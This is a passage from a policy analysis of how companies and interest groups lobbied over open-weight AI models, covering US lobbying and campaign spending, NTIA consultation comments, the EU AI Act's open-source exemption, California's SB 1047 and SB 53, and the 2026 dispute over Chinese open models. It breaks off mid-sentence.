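The filings don't show whether opponents of open weights were winning, even though the two closed developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, spent $3.17 million on lobbying to Nvidia's $1.25 million. OpenAI and Anthropic reported lobbying on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them other reasons to seek influence in Washington. Rules on open weights could have come up under cybersecurity or procurement, or not at all. Nvidia publicly defended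 open weights in its letter of July 2026, but its total also covers its lobbying on other issues. POGO cites a count of at least 99 bills on AI in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms.

These companies don't all want less regulation, either. Anthropic has called for mandatory testing of capable models, so some of its money probably went towards more regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore probably exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

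The issues listed in a downstream user's lobbying filing matter more than the total spent. If Airbnb or DoorDash named open-weight models in a filing, that would be direct evidence that the company had lobbied on the subject, but it wouldn't show what the company had asked for. An entry that mentioned only "artificial intelligence" wouldn't show whether the lobbying covered open-weight models. A company could also lobby through a trade association, whose filing wouldn't show which members had wanted the lobbying.

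### Campaign money

Far more money has gone into elections. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 to promote policies friendly to the AI industry and has received more than $140 million. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir. In 2026 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $50 million, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million.

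Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action to support AI regulation. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and later clarified that the group could not spend the money on election advertisements. Dario Amodei gave another $1 million.

By late October 2026, Leading the Future had spent about $35 million on the year's elections and Public First Action about $24 million. Each spent the most on Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's safety law for large AI developers. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing him, and Public First Action spent $13.2 million supporting him.

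Neither Public First Action nor Leading the Future began as a campaign about open weights. Public First Action wants more transparency from leading developers, export controls on advanced chips, and freedom for states to pass their own AI laws. A supporter of open models could agree with all of that. Leading the Future opposes many AI rules, but its donors have different interests in open models. Andreessen Horowitz defended open models to the US government in 2024, while Brockman's company earns most of its money from closed ones. Both donors could oppose a broad safety law but disagree about a ban on Chinese open models.

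Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, has reportedly paid social media influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat. If the campaign worked, a company like Airbnb would find it harder to defend its use of Qwen. So a donation to Leading the Future doesn't necessarily support open-weight models, even when the donor favours them.

Campaign records also have gaps. Nonprofits such as Build American AI generally don't have to name their donors publicly. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission that super PACs linked to Leading the Future had hidden payments by sending them through shell companies.

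### Who commented on open weights in 2024

Public comments are more useful than spending totals because commenters explain what they want. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, asked for public comment on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. President Biden had ordered the consultation the year before. NTIA counted 332 written comments, and Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, counted 326 after removing duplicates.

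| Type of commenter | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 74% |
| Companies | 30 | 9% |
| Think tanks, universities and research institutes | 25 | 8% |
| Nonprofits and charities | 17 | 5% |
| Business and trade associations | 9 | 3% |
| Other | 4 | 1% |

Most commenters seemed to support open models, though many also mentioned risks. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) reports that the 81 anonymous individuals were strongly in favour. The wider public may have been less keen. Aaronson cites a 2023 poll of 1,128 people in which 23 percent supported making powerful AI models open source, 47 percent opposed it and 30 percent didn't know. The question mentioned biological weapons and asked only about "powerful" models, so people might have objected less to open models for routine tasks such as sorting invoices. Still, people who write to an agency about open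 models are probably not typical of voters.

Companies wrote only 9 percent of the comments to NTIA, but they don't seem to have been unusually reluctant to discuss open weights. Aaronson and Moreno also examined a 2023 Australian consultation on responsible AI, in which companies wrote 24 percent of the published submissions. Most of the difference comes from the large number of individuals who wrote to NTIA. If individuals are excluded, companies wrote 35 percent of the American comments and 37 percent of the Australian ones.

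Neither analysis counts downstream users separately. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises comments from 12 companies, of which Uber is the clearest downstream user. Uber argued that widely available weights would speed up innovation and increase competition. The other 11 included developers of open models such as Meta and Stability AI, the chip maker Intel, the model library Hugging Face, and companies that sell AI tools to other businesses. The Open Source Initiative promotes open source and chose which comments to summarise, so it may have left out other downstream users.

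Two of the 12 were investors, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Y Combinator told NTIA that a growing number of start-ups were using open models to build new products. Olson's argument may explain why an investor would write when the start-ups might not. A firm with shares in hundreds of start-ups has far more at stake than any one of them.

Trade associations can solve the same problem, because their members already pay dues for other reasons. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents businesses of all kinds, told NTIA that open-source technology would drive economic growth and warned against acting on "unsubstantiated concerns". According to the Open Source Initiative's summary of comments, SIIA (2024), an association of about 375 software and information companies, praised openness for giving more organisations access to models they couldn't afford to develop. Aaronson's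 table counts each association's comment once, however many of its members use open models, so it could make downstream users look less active than they were. But it may also be that a few large members wanted the comment and most had no opinion.

Suppliers and users didn't want exactly the same rules. Databricks, which sells data and AI tools to businesses, asked NTIA to allow open weights even for the most advanced models. It also wanted regulation of highly capable models to focus on consumer-facing and high-risk uses and to place most of the duties on the deployer, the business that puts the model to use. Many of Databricks' customers would be deployers. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a safety duty that falls only on the user can make the developer richer and the user poorer. A downstream user that joined a coalition to keep open models legal could therefore have allies proposing that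 it carry the regulatory burden.

### What the government adopted

NTIA's July 2024 decision to monitor open models rather than restrict them broadly matched what most commenters wanted. Public Knowledge, a campaign group that had commented in favour of openness, welcomed the decision and said a diverse range of people had informed it through the comment process. But Aaronson found that NTIA's report barely referred to the comments and gave no details of the public response.

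The comments may have influenced officials who didn't cite them. But NTIA also did its own research and could have reached the same conclusion without the comments, so their match with the report is weak evidence of business influence. It is even weaker evidence of influence by downstream users, because few comments have been identified as theirs.

The Trump administration held a much larger consultation in 2025 on a national AI Action Plan. It received more than 10,000 comments, but that total doesn't show how many came from downstream users. The plan, which the White House published that July, encouraged open-source and open-weight AI and left it to developers to decide whether to release their models. Among its reasons were that start-ups can use open models without depending on a closed developer, and that many businesses hold sensitive data that they can't send to one.

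The administration also hoped that American open models would become standard in other countries, so it is hard to credit the commenters with the result. That goal also limited how much a business using Qwen could gain from the plan, which called for government tests of Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. Officials could promote open weights and remain hostile to the Chinese open models that many American companies were using.

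### How businesses argue in their comments

Tran and colleagues' November 2026 study found less evidence in business comments than in most others of the same length. It also shows what kinds of source each group cites. To choose the comments, the researchers searched the government's register of rules and notices and found 208 documents that might concern AI. They kept 40 requests or proposals, from ten agencies, that were clearly about AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

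These had attracted 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, along with duplicates and attachments with no usable text, which left 2,664. They hand-checked samples of the citations their language models had extracted.

| Type of commenter | Citations in a comment of typical length | Research articles cited, relative to businesses | Legal sources cited, relative to businesses |
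|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 9.6 | 8.2 | 1.2 |

Businesses mostly cited websites, while trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Chance could explain why associations cited slightly more research articles, and why the figures for legal citations were higher for government bodies and universities. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and associations divide the work, with companies describing their own experience and associations making the legal case. If so, a downstream user could support a comment from the Chamber of Commerce by describing how it uses an open model, and leave the legal argument to the association's staff.

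About half of businesses' comments cited their own work, and the difference from other groups could be due to chance. Across all groups, 38 of the 779 commenters made 55 percent of the citations to commenters' own material, and 10 of those 38 were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, though, 64 percent of the citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 percent for universities.

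The study's title comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between issue advocates, who use evidence to narrow the choice to a favoured policy, and honest brokers, who use it to show policymakers a wider range of options. Tran and colleagues describe businesses as issue advocates and civil society groups as honest brokers. The citation counts can't really establish this, because a campaign group could cite 20 sources that all support the same policy. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't record which options each comment endorsed or how it used its citations.

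The study is also less useful for judging downstream users for two reasons. It puts all businesses in one category, so a chip maker with a large policy department counts the same as a delivery company that runs Qwen. It also leaves out very short comments. A one-page comment from the owner of a small software company, explaining that a ban would ruin its product, would not have been among the 2,664, although a sympathetic official might have remembered it.

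### What policy experts said about influence

Much lobbying happens in private, so researchers have also interviewed people who work near it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four were with experts from European or British organisations. The researchers showed interviewees a list of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

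| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meetings, dinners, events and formal lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or otherwise shaping research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting information about AI systems | 9 |
| Status | Relying on officials' respect for technical experts and executives | 7 |
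| Media capture | Shaping news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money and other benefits | 4 |

Lobbying filings would record only part of the advocacy and almost none of the agenda-setting. Interviewees described companies hosting workshops on which AI risks matter, or telling officials that regulation would help China win an arms race. One mentioned companies opposing rules on open-source models by arguing that "open source is an engine of economic growth". Such an argument can spread without further lobbying once officials and journalists repeat it.

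Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. When they worried about capture, they mostly feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to limit competition, and two of those were sceptical. One said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when it already costs a billion dollars to train a model. The interviews support the charge of corrosive capture against opponents of regulation more than they support the claim that closed developers use safety rules to shut out open rivals. But the interviewees were talking about early 2024. Since then, cheap Chinese open models have become serious competitors to American closed ones, so closed developers have had more to gain from restrictions.

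The interviews also help interpret trade associations' comments. Wei and colleagues report that larger companies may have more control over an association's decisions, and that officials may mistake its position for an industry consensus. An association's support for open models could therefore reflect the interests of a few large suppliers even when most of its members are downstream users. It could also hide disagreement between members that sell closed models and members that rely on open ones.

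Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common each channel is, and the researchers did not choose the interviewees at random. The counts show in how many interviews a channel came up as important, not how much it changed policy. Showing interviewees a list may also have prompted answers they wouldn't have given unaided. The researchers excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, which made it easier for interviewees to speak critically but left out the people who know most about companies' plans. None of the interviews was with a downstream user, who could have explained why a business that depends on an open model decides to lobby or stay quiet.

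## Two legislative disputes: the EU AI Act and California's SB 1047

Successive drafts of a bill are better evidence of lobbying's influence than lobbying filings and consultation comments, which rarely connect a company's request to a change in the law. Anyone can compare what a group asked for with what legislators wrote in the next draft. In 2023 and 2024, legislators in Brussels and Sacramento rewrote AI bills after developers of open models objected. The European Union's AI Act became law with a partial exemption for open models. California's legislature passed a softened version of SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Businesses that only used open models had little visible role in either dispute, although the final texts spared nearly all of them.

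### The open-source exemption in successive EU drafts

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have regulated AI according to how it was used. A system that ranked job applicants would face strict duties, and one that recommended films would face almost none. The proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models and no exemption for open-source ones.

The European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). It added duties for developers of foundation models, then the usual term for large models that others could adapt. These developers would have to test for risks and reduce them, document the model and register it in an EU database. Parliament also added an exemption from most of the Act for free and open-source AI components, but the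 exemption did not cover foundation models. Stability AI, which published the weights of its image generator, would therefore have had much the same duties as OpenAI.

Open-source groups had anticipated this. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), which analysed the committee version in May, welcomed its extra safeguards but, as the title suggests, questioned its effect on open developers. Creative Commons' *European Parliament Gives Green Light to AI Act* (2023) argued that developers should not fall under the Act merely for collaborating on open-source software or posting it in a public repository.

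Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* identified a contradiction in the draft. The recitals, which explain a law but don't bind anyone, implied that a free model in a public repository was not on the market. The binding articles denied models the exemption and treated any supply of a model to a deployer as putting it into service. Stability AI proposed rewording the articles to match the recitals and narrowing the definition of a foundation model so that the Act would not cover weather models or tools that sort posts for moderators.

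| Text | Duties on model developers | Treatment of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None specific to models | No exemption |
| Parliament's version, June 2023 | Binding duties for all foundation models | Exemption for components, but not for foundation models |
| French, German and Italian paper, November 2023 | Codes of conduct, with no penalties at first | Same as for closed models |
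| Final Act, 2024 | Binding duties for general-purpose models, and more for those with systemic risk | Exemption from some duties, unless the model has systemic risk |

The groups that asked for the exemption mostly made open models, hosted them or campaigned for openness. Businesses that used AI were more visible in a different campaign. In June 2023, more than 150 executives, including some from Siemens, Renault and Airbus, signed an open letter warning that Parliament's rules on foundation models would damage European competitiveness. They objected equally to the rules for closed and open models, so the letter is weak evidence that their companies depended on open weights.

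### Should developers or deployers carry the duties?

Suppose a small company uses a model from the French start-up Mistral to build a tool that ranks job applicants. If the law regulates only the application, the company has to show that the tool works fairly, although only Mistral knows how it trained the model. If the law also regulates the model, Mistral has to supply some of that information. Businesses that build on open models would usually prefer the law to cover both, unless this discouraged Mistral from publishing its weights.

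This question nearly ended the negotiations on the final text between Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents the national governments. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), Germany, France and Italy suddenly turned against regulating foundation models at a meeting of a Council working group on 9 November 2023. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early.

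The three governments then set out their alternative in a joint paper. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that they wanted codes of conduct for model developers, initially without penalties. They argued that the risks come from how people apply AI, not from the technology itself, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Companies that offered high-risk applications would face stricter rules. For example, the rules would cover the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model behind it (Fortune, 2023).

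A duty on users alone would favour developers, as in Laufer and colleagues' model. Where the duty fell made little difference to OpenAI, which sells both the app and the model, but a much larger difference to a company building on somebody else's model.

Two European developers, Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha, supported the governments' position. TIME reported that both had advocated against regulating foundation models. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who had been France's digital minister and was close to President Macron, led the company's lobbying. Fortune noted that Aleph Alpha had money from SAP and Bosch, two of Germany's largest companies, and that the German government was promoting it enthusiastically.

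Only Mistral was then known for open weights; Aleph Alpha mainly sold closed models to businesses and governments. Both companies therefore stood to gain from avoiding duties on developers, but an exemption for open models would have satisfied only Mistral. As investors in Aleph Alpha, SAP and Bosch gained if it escaped regulation, but they also put AI into their own products and could have ended up with duties that Aleph Alpha avoided.

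The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, argued for regulating its members' suppliers, the developers of foundation models, so that its members would not have to carry the legal duties alone. This is the clearest sign of organised downstream users in the EU dispute.

AI experts also objected. They wrote to the German government on 28 November to warn against dropping foundation models from the Act, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law. Negotiators had already met on 21 November to discuss a softer proposal, which TIME described as a setback for Parliament.

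On 8 December, negotiators reached a deal that imposed binding duties on model developers, so France, Germany and Italy lost on their main demand. They did get light duties for most models, with heavier ones only for the most powerful. But negotiators had been discussing such tiers since October, before the joint paper, so the paper probably reduced the duties in the lighter tier but didn't introduce the tier itself. The final text also extended the open-source exemption to models, which Stability AI and others had wanted since the summer.

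In February 2024, less than three months after the deal, Mistral released its best model, Mistral Large, as a closed product and announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Several members of Parliament complained that they had made concessions for a European champion of open models. Mistral kept publishing the weights of other models, but the closed release showed that its support for openness depended on what it was selling.

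### Which duties an open developer escapes

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission explains how it intends to enforce them in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind the courts, but developers have good reason to follow them. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

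| Duty | Closed model | Qualifying open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to businesses that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
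| Evaluate and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | No | No | Yes |

The Commission says the waivers are justified because open models can help research and economic growth, and because a developer that publishes the weights, architecture and instructions for use has already provided much of the transparency the paperwork is meant to ensure. But publishing weights reveals little about the training data, so the duties to summarize that data and to address copyright still apply.

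This exemption puts downstream users at a disadvantage, because the information that an open developer need not supply is meant for them. To qualify, the developer must still publish the model's capabilities, its limitations and the technical means of building it into other systems. But unlike a business that uses a closed model, a business that uses Qwen cannot demand documentation that the developer must keep up to date.

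The waivers are also modest. Avoiding some documentation and the cost of a representative is unlikely to persuade a successful closed developer to give its model away. The exemption probably mainly helps developers that would have published their weights anyway.

### Powerful models and paid models

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act defines by reference to the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can contest this and the Commission can add other models. Openness doesn't ensure that anyone tests such a model before release, and the developer can't withdraw the weights later. Of the extra duties that apply to these models, evaluation and incident reporting remain useful after the developer publishes the weights, but protecting the weights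 from theft then has little purpose.

The largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so it could not use the exemption. Its licence would also have been an obstacle, because it required companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta. The Commission disqualifies licences that set limits based on user numbers, ban commercial use, or require users to buy a separate commercial licence for particular uses. It allows developers to restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate.

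A model loses the exemption if users have to pay to use it. This includes the common arrangement in which academics use a model free and businesses pay. A model also loses the exemption if it is available only on the developer's own website and that site charges for access or shows advertisements. The developer can still sell optional support, extra tools or a premium version, as long as the basic model remains free and fully usable. Collecting users' personal data counts as payment unless the developer needs the data strictly for security.

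Alibaba can publish a small Qwen model under a permissive licence, earn money from cloud computing and keep the exemption for that model. A developer that started asking large commercial users to negotiate fees would lose the exemption. The rule therefore makes some developers choose between charging their heaviest users and avoiding paperwork. Most would presumably charge, since free models are expensive to produce.

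### When a business that modifies a model becomes a provider

A downstream user that fine-tunes a model usually takes on none of these duties. The European Commission treats the user as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rule of thumb is that such a change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

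This threshold is high. Suppose a developer trained a model on 30 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so a business that kept the same number of weights would have to train the model on about 10 trillion more tokens to cross the threshold. Training it on one billion tokens of customer-support records would use a ten-thousandth of that compute.

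If the original model's training compute is unknown and the business can't estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it does not. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications now qualify but expects more to do so as businesses use more compute for further training.

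A business that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them, unless the original model has systemic risk. In that case, it must notify the Commission and take on all the risk duties. Anysphere, which sells a coding model built on one from Moonshot, is closer to this situation than Airbnb is. A company that keeps a heavily modified model in-house may still have these duties, because the Commission counts some essential internal uses as placing a model on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are outside the Act.

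The Commission can treat a business as a model's provider even if the business has not modified the model. This happens when a developer outside the EU has clearly excluded the EU from its model's distribution and use, and the business sells a product containing that model in Europe. The business would then need to produce documentation and a summary of training data for a model it had no part in training. Most businesses could not do this, so the developer's exclusion works much like a ban.

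### The EU rules in late 2026

The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand information, test models and order their withdrawal from the market. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

Businesses won a delay in July 2026 to a different part of the Act, the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit decisions. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that amendments postponed these duties by 16 months, to December 2027. The technical standards needed for compliance weren't ready, and both industry and national governments had raised concerns. The duties for general-purpose models stayed the same. A business that ranks job applicants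 with an open model therefore has longer to comply, but the model's developer does not. The delay applies equally to businesses using closed models, so it doesn't suggest that dependence on open weights gave anyone extra influence.

The Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office also opened a channel for downstream businesses to report problems with their suppliers, and the Act gives these businesses a right to complain about a provider that breaks the rules. A start-up can use this right without paying for a campaign, though it may hesitate to report a developer whose next model it wants.

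Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Both companies develop mainly closed models, so these inquiries leave the limits of the open-source exemption largely untested. Uuk also describes a complaint, made in an open letter, that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. An open developer near the 10²⁵ threshold would have an obvious reason to give a low estimate of its training compute.

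### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It was meant to prevent AI from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage through, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The final version covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million.

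Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable the harms in the bill, and take reasonable care to prevent them. An independent auditor would have checked compliance each year. The bill would also have placed duties on companies that rented out enough computing power to train a covered model.

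Open developers objected that an early version of SB 1047 defined a full shutdown to include copies and derivative models. A developer cannot shut down other people's copies of an open model, so critics read the definition as a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models. Open developers also objected that they might be held responsible for what other people did with their models, even after those people had removed the safeguards.

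Meta, Hugging Face, the Mozilla Foundation and the research group EleutherAI made this argument. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, and Y Combinator sent a letter that more than 100 start-ups supported. OpenAI and Google also opposed the bill, so the opposition is hard to describe as a coalition for open weights. OpenAI's stated reason was that the federal government should regulate these risks.

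### How the bill changed

Wiener accepted changes in several rounds, ending in August 2024.

| Subject | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | More than 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million |
| Shutdown | Included copies and derivative models | Only models under the developer's control |
| Fine-tuned models | Stayed the original developer's responsibility, however much others changed them | A business that spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, and used enough computing, became responsible for the result |
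| Standard of safety | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Penalties | The attorney general could seek them before any harm | Generally available only after harm or an imminent threat |
| False statements to the state | Possible prosecution for perjury | No perjury provision |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models |

The first three changes matter most for open models. Start-ups and universities were reassured by the cost threshold that they would not become covered developers by accident. The shutdown change removed a duty that open developers could not meet. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) accordingly described the shutdown duty as covering models that companies "directly control". The new spending limit for fine-tuning protected almost every downstream user. A company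 that spent $50,000 adapting Llama would have reached 0.5% of that limit.

Other changes helped closed developers at least as much. Anthropic had asked for less enforcement before any harm occurred, and it said in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the legislature placed the new board within an existing agency. The board would have been equally important to open and closed developers.

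Under SB 1047, if a user fine-tuned a covered open model for less than $10 million and then caused a disaster, an original developer such as Meta could still have faced a claim that it had not taken reasonable care. Meta might have responded by testing future models more thoroughly, publishing only weaker ones, or keeping the best ones closed. The bill would therefore have affected most downstream users through Meta's decisions rather than through duties of their own.

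That may be why the amendments did not end the start-ups' opposition. By the threshold-splitting argument from interest-group theory, exempting small users should have given them less reason to object, but Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz continued to campaign after the August changes. Start-ups may have cared about the models they expected to use the following year. Or many may have signed a letter in June and done nothing afterwards, leaving the campaign to the investors who had organised it. A list of signatures doesn't show which was more common.

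### The veto

The campaign changed the bill's text but did not stop both houses of the legislature from passing it in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to thresholds based on cost and computing power. He argued that a small, specialised model could be as dangerous as a large one, and that a law that ignored small models might give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to basic functions whenever a large system performed them, regardless of whether the system was used in a risky setting or with sensitive data.

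Neither objection, if written into law, would help most users of open models. A law that covered dangerous small models would reach many more open-weight releases. A law that focused on risky settings would move duties from developers to deployers, as France, Germany and Italy had wanted in Brussels. A hospital using a fine-tuned open model might have no duties under SB 1047 but heavy ones under the approach Newsom seemed to prefer.

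Newsom's veto message did not mention open source or open weights. But 12 days earlier, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce, he had said he worried about the bill's chilling effect on the open-source community. He had evidently heard the open-model campaign's arguments, though he justified the veto on other grounds. He had other reasons for caution as well, and began his case in the message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

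Business groups welcomed the veto. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have stifled innovation and put California's position as a global centre of innovation at risk. Economic Security California Action, a campaign group and one of the bill's sponsors, claimed in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that the public overwhelmingly supported the bill. The headline refers to polling, but people asked about preventing AI disasters may not have thought about fine-tuning or cloud costs. If the public did support the bill, the veto is a counterexample to the idea that business loses once the public pays attention.

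### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill that Wiener had also written. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. SB 53 neither requires a shutdown capability nor forbids developers to release a dangerous model.

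The law does not exempt open weights. It counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deploying it, so a developer that publishes weights must also publish the accompanying report. A large developer's framework must explain how it protects unreleased weights from theft, but the law sensibly does not require this for weights that anyone can download.

A business that runs or lightly adapts somebody else's model has no duties under SB 53. Airbnb and DoorDash both earn far more than the law's $500 million revenue limit, but they have no duties because they have not trained a frontier model. However, a model's computing total under the law includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training, so a lawyer could argue about whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model becomes a developer itself. SB 1047 had settled that question more clearly with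 its $10 million limit.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's SB 53. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it would have covered some models distilled from a frontier model at a cost above $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a version that closely follows SB 53. It applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, which must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. As in California, open weights get no general exemption, and the law doesn't cover businesses that only use a model.

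These laws require so much less than SB 1047 would have that open developers lose little by not having an exemption. They can comply and still publish the weights. For a downstream user, a law with light duties and no exemption may be better than one like the EU AI Act, whose exemption doesn't cover the most capable models.

### Lobbying, industrial policy or conviction?

Several accounts attribute the November 2023 reversal in Brussels to lobbying. Taylor Wessing and Verfassungsblog describe France, Germany and Italy as acting under pressure from AI companies. The timing is consistent with that explanation, and Cédric O's connections gave Mistral unusual access. But neither account shows what ministers heard in private or what they would have done otherwise. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, the evidence is good that the companies wanted weaker rules and acted to get them,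 but only moderate that they caused the change.

Industrial policy would explain much of the same behaviour. A French minister who wanted a national rival to OpenAI had reason to worry that regulation might be expensive, even without hearing it from Mistral. Italy joined the other two governments although it had no developer as prominent as Mistral or Aleph Alpha. That suggests a broader wish to promote European AI, but Italy could also have been supporting its allies.

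Politicians may also have believed what they said. The three governments argued that the law should regulate applications, which was close to the Commission's original 2021 plan, written before Mistral existed. Newsom made a similar argument in California, but his later signing of SB 53 gives some reason to doubt that he fully believed it. That law uses a computing threshold like the one he had criticised and applies regardless of where a business uses the model. He seems to have objected more to the strength of SB 1047's duties than to how it selected models. An expert report he had commissioned came out between the two bills and could also have changed his mind.

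Lobbying best explains the details of the legislation. The shutdown clause and the $10 million threshold answered specific complaints, and Wiener probably wouldn't have written them otherwise. Open-source groups also asked Brussels for an exemption that covered models, and they got part of it. The same groups did much worse on the larger question of whether to regulate developers at all. The EU adopted binding duties, and the California legislature passed its bill. Opponents won in California only because the governor agreed with them, which fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that the chief executive's position matters more than resources.

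Downstream users don't appear to have decided either case. In Brussels, the small companies' association got the duties on developers that it wanted, but Parliament wanted them too and had voted for such duties months earlier. In California, start-ups made the campaign more sympathetic, but investors and developers ran it. Legislators still gave users generous protection, perhaps to avoid being accused of hurting small business. Users could have had much the same result if they had stayed out of both disputes, which is roughly what Olson would expect most of them to do.

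Two cases can show how a coalition wins a particular clause, but not how often it succeeds. They also can't cleanly separate the three explanations, because all three predict the same outcome here. Developers wanted lighter rules, governments wanted a successful local industry, and several leaders doubted that models were the right thing to regulate. A better test would be a dispute over open models from a foreign rival, where a government's industrial policy would conflict with the interests of businesses that use them.

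## The 2026 dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In the summer of 2026, the US government considered restricting Chinese open-weight models that many American companies were using. Unlike the disputes in Brussels and Sacramento, this one set industrial policy against the interests of those companies. More than 270 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights, and by the autumn the government had not imposed a general ban. But the administration had dropped or delayed several similar restrictions before anyone signed the letter.

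### From Kimi K3 to the open letter

Officials were discussing Chinese open models before Moonshot released Kimi K3. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Washington confronts China's open-source models* on 15 July that people in Washington had been talking for weeks about a coming White House move. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next day but did not publish its weights until 27 July, according to Feng (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*. Nobody in the United States could therefore download the model for most of the dispute it set off.

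On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that momentum for a ban was growing again. The administration had considered four measures in 2025:

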